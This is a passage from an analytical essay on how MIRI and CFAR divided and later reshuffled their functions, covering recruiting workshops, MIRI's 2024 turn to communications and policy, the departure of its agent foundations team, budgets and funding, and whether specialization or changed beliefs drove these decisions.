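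MIRI stopped teaching the general public to reason, but it kept teaching mathematicians about alignment. Between 2013 and 2018 it held workshops where researchers from different backgrounds worked on its research problems, and it paid for groups in other countries to run their own.

### How CFAR came to recruit for MIRI

A CFAR workshop lasts four and a half days. About 25 guests take classes in reasoning techniques and apply them to problems in their own lives. Around 1,900 people have attended a CFAR program of at least that length.

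Some of CFAR's funders had aims other than improving people's reasoning. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* describes a two-year grant of $1,035,000, made mainly because the workshops introduced people to effective altruism or strengthened their ties to it.

When CFAR announced its focus on AI safety in December 2016, Salamon argued that people's failure to think well together hurt the field more than a shortage of supporters did. She wanted to teach AI researchers and graduate students, effective altruists who were choosing careers, and people with a serious interest in how thinking works. CFAR would continue its general workshops, with less direct attention, because it valued having an independent rationality community and needed the fees.

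Salamon compared the change to Muehlhauser's reforms at the Singularity Institute, which she said had replaced chaos with a simple structure. The comparison is odd, because the institute had simplified partly by handing off rationality training, while CFAR was simplifying by adopting the institute's cause. Evidently, wanting a clear mission can lead two organizations either to separate or to move closer together.

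Several readers disliked the announcement. One had enjoyed a workshop that May and had been willing to go partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, "or at least pretends to be separate" (the two shared staff and an office). Another, a donor who was considering leaving, feared that people who worked and socialized mainly with others who worried about AI would come to favor methods of reasoning that supported that worry.

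MIRI's hiring plans soon brought it even closer to CFAR. In 2017 MIRI added a line of alignment research that required a lot of engineering, so it needed programmers as well as mathematicians. Its spending rose from $2.1 million that year to $3.5 million in 2018. MIRI (2018) forecast about $4.8 million for 2019, with nearly all the uncertainty coming from how many people it would be able to hire.

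CFAR had already run a summer program to steer promising people toward MIRI, and its staff looked for possible recruits at ordinary workshops. Around 2018, some of the staff developed AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a workshop for programmers. AIRCS started as a fairly independent project that sometimes used CFAR's logistical help, and became one of the two or three most important things CFAR did. MIRI paid its direct expenses and lent researchers to help run it. When someone guessed in 2021 that CFAR was about 60 percent a hiring ground for MIRI, Salamon said this had been true for several years but no longer was.

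The pandemic interrupted AIRCS in 2020. It didn't resume after vaccines became available, mainly, Salamon said, because MIRI had ended the research programs it was hiring for. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed." With no positions to fill, MIRI had little reason to pay for the workshops or lend its researchers. Salamon was willing to run something similar for other groups if they contributed money or researchers.

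If AIRCS had belonged to MIRI, it would probably have closed at the same time. Being separate helped CFAR survive, but it couldn't save AIRCS, which had only one client. MATS is less exposed to this risk because its mentors come from many employers.

CFAR wasn't neutral either, even though it was separate from MIRI. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, a post from late 2025, Salamon writes on CFAR's behalf that most of its donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people concerned about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to help with AI risk in some other way. At workshops she paid most attention to guests who were good at mathematics or computer science and thought the way MIRI did, and to those who might donate or organize. She was too tired and frightened about AI to take much interest in anyone else, and she thinks the alumni community became narrower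 as a result. Salamon has since rejected this approach, so she may be judging it harshly. But her account weakens the claim that an independent training organization will give newcomers a balanced view of the field.

### MIRI puts communication first

MIRI spent much of 2021 and 2022 looking for a more promising plan. It supported its remaining research on a smaller scale, published its pessimistic view of the situation, and helped set up a shared office for Redwood and other safety groups. Malo Bourgon became chief executive in 2023. In a strategy update in early 2024, MIRI listed policy, communications and research as its objectives and expected the first two to take priority. Through its policy work, MIRI sought an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

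Bourgon said the change came about because MIRI's leaders had become more doubtful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public had taken their warnings more seriously than they expected. An article by Yudkowsky in TIME was the magazine's most-visited web page for a week in March 2023. Later that year Bourgon attended a US Senate forum, where Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. Bourgon thought political efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to.

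The update recorded one dissent, from Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, who thought research was MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term. In her view, regulators, government scientists and decision makers at AI companies lacked good technical arguments about the risk, and MIRI was unusually well placed to supply them. A reader raised the related problem that MIRI had hired its staff largely for technical ability and optimism about alignment, which aren't the skills a campaign needs. MIRI dealt with this partly by hiring different people. MIRI (2024) reported that it had spent the past year recruiting and training staff for new communications and governance teams.

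The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. The team worked on the theory of what it means for a system to have goals, reason about itself and make decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares had sponsored it from the start but no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results in time. MIRI said in its newsletter that its leaders had considered changing the team's focus, or keeping it as an independent group with its own restricted funding and MIRI as its fiscal sponsor, but decided that parting ways made more sense.

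The researchers didn't leave as a new organization. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (abramdemski, 2024) wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been without a job for more than a month. He had lost much of his research time in the first half of the year to discussions about the team's future, and then to job and grant applications. Someone helping the researchers find a fiscal sponsor expected most of them to get one, but said they hadn't agreed on a leader or an agenda. By contrast, MATS and METR had leaders and committed donors before they left their hosts.

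The same person had drafted an open letter against the closure but decided not to publish it. After talking to the team, this person thought the researchers would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agendas than staying with leaders who had lost hope in the work. Another commenter thought the split would let MIRI be more controversial without harming the research, and let the researchers seek money from funders who disliked MIRI's politics. These are good arguments for separate organizations, but they came from onlookers after MIRI had decided.

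One reader asked why MIRI, which wanted a pause in AI development, would give up research that a pause was supposed to make time for. MIRI's Rob Bensinger replied that it still sponsored some alignment research and that he expected it to sponsor more. He said its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep funding that work themselves, though he thought it was good that the work existed.

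Another reader wondered what would have happened if MIRI had never sold the Singularity Summit. A large annual conference might have been very useful by 2024 for a campaign aimed at the public. MIRI had good reasons to sell it in 2012, but an organization whose priorities change may later want something it gave up.

### Budgets and staff since the change

MIRI's *Independent Auditors’ Report for 2025* shows how quickly the money moved.

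| MIRI's spending | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $3.25 million | $1.76 million |
| Outreach | $1.76 million | $3.80 million |
| Management and fundraising | $1.47 million | $2.09 million |
| Total | $6.48 million | $7.66 million |

The table understates how far MIRI has moved from alignment research, because it counts most of MIRI's governance work as research. MIRI (2025) said it still did a small amount of alignment work in-house, and the auditors' notes still describe it as pursuing its purpose by studying the mathematics of intelligent behavior. Some of the increase in outreach may be temporary, because it went toward *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, but MIRI spent far more producing and promoting it than it earned from it. MIRI's advertising spending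 rose from $250 in 2024 to about $350,000.

At the end of 2025 the communications team had about seven full-time staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI's central forecast for its 2026 budget was about $8 million, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and $2.6 million for operations. The December fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, including matching funds, against a target of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported a further $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together, the donations roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

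In June 2026 MIRI started AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) acknowledges that longtime readers may be surprised that it covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction, MIRI's main subject. MIRI hopes that people who come for the other subjects will stay for that one, much as the Summit once attracted people with talks on all kinds of technology. MIRI also publishes policy memos, including one on Chinese statements about international AI governance. Its governance researchers mentor juniors through other organizations' programs, and the team planned its own fellowship for 2026. MIRI therefore combines research with training and outreach again, though its research and training are now mostly about governance.

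CFAR has become much smaller. It was largely inactive from 2020, apart from a workshop in 2022, until it returned in 2025. It then asked people to call it "A Center for Applied Rationality," because it no longer wanted to look like the one official home of the subject. Its curriculum developers, of whom there are about eight, work very part-time for hourly pay, unlike most of their predecessors. Salamon thinks this is healthier for them, and that people who don't depend on CFAR for a living can discuss more freely whether it should change course or close.

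In 2025 CFAR received $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $166,000 from a private donor. Together these were less than one year of the old Open Philanthropy grant. CFAR missed its target in the fundraiser that followed, and Salamon says it doesn't yet have a proven way to support itself. It held workshops in November 2025 and January 2026, and *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (Davis_Kingsley and pregreene) announced another for the end of September. CFAR is more independent of MIRI than in 2019, but it has lost the recruiting role that many of its donors were paying for.

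### Better focus or different beliefs

MIRI gave up most of its outreach to do research, then cut its research eleven years later to return to outreach. A supporter of specialization could argue that both decisions were right because doing fewer things made MIRI more effective, and that circumstances determined which things it should do.

There is some evidence for this. Soares (2015) announced MIRI's biggest fundraiser up to then, which raised $631,957 from 263 donors. In 2016 its researchers published a well-regarded paper on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy's support grew from $500,000 in 2016 to a two-year grant of $7.7 million in 2020. After MIRI turned to communications, it produced a bestseller and broke its fundraising record again.

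But most of these successes have other possible causes. Funding for AI safety grew quickly in the 2010s, and MIRI received large gifts from people who made fortunes in cryptocurrency. ChatGPT made the public far more interested in AI in 2023. Yudkowsky's TIME article also appeared more than a year before the agent foundations team left, so employing theorists hadn't stopped MIRI from reaching a large audience.

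The earlier research probably helps the present campaign. The Brazilian magazine Exame wrote in its interview with Soares, *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), that his warning carried more weight because he had spent a decade on the technical problem before giving up on it. An organization that had only campaigned couldn't have offered a spokesman with that background.

MIRI's changed beliefs explain the events of 2024 better than a need for focus does. MIRI gave them as its reason, and it didn't complain that research was distracting its leaders. Donors weren't obviously forcing the change either, since MIRI was spending mainly money it had received in 2020 and 2021, and took in only about $174,000 in contributions in 2024.

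CFAR's separation from MIRI is better evidence for specialization than MIRI's 2024 split from its agent foundations researchers. MIRI's leaders still valued rationality training when they handed it to CFAR, as Muehlhauser's defense of it shows. By 2024, they had lost hope in agent foundations, and they left the researchers to find their own support. But CFAR's separation mattered less once MIRI needed programmers. At MIRI, the leaders' view of what was most urgent seems to have determined which functions stayed together more than any general advantage of specializing did.

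Records of how MIRI's leaders spent their time would help test this. If focus was what mattered, Bourgon and Soares should have had noticeably more time for communications after the theorists left. A small team that largely directed its own work may have needed little of their attention, in which case closing it would have freed little of their time.

A comparison with similar organizations would also help. The Center for AI Safety did both research and public advocacy throughout MIRI's transition. If MIRI's outreach became more effective per dollar after 2024 and the Center's didn't, specialization would look more valuable. The comparison would need a better measure than book sales or donations, such as how many policymakers each organization had persuaded to act.

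MIRI's leaders might also regain some hope in alignment research. If they still saw an advantage in specializing, they would encourage someone else to start a research group. If pessimism had been their only reason for not doing research, they would hire researchers to work alongside the communications team, which is closer to what Bensinger expected in 2024.
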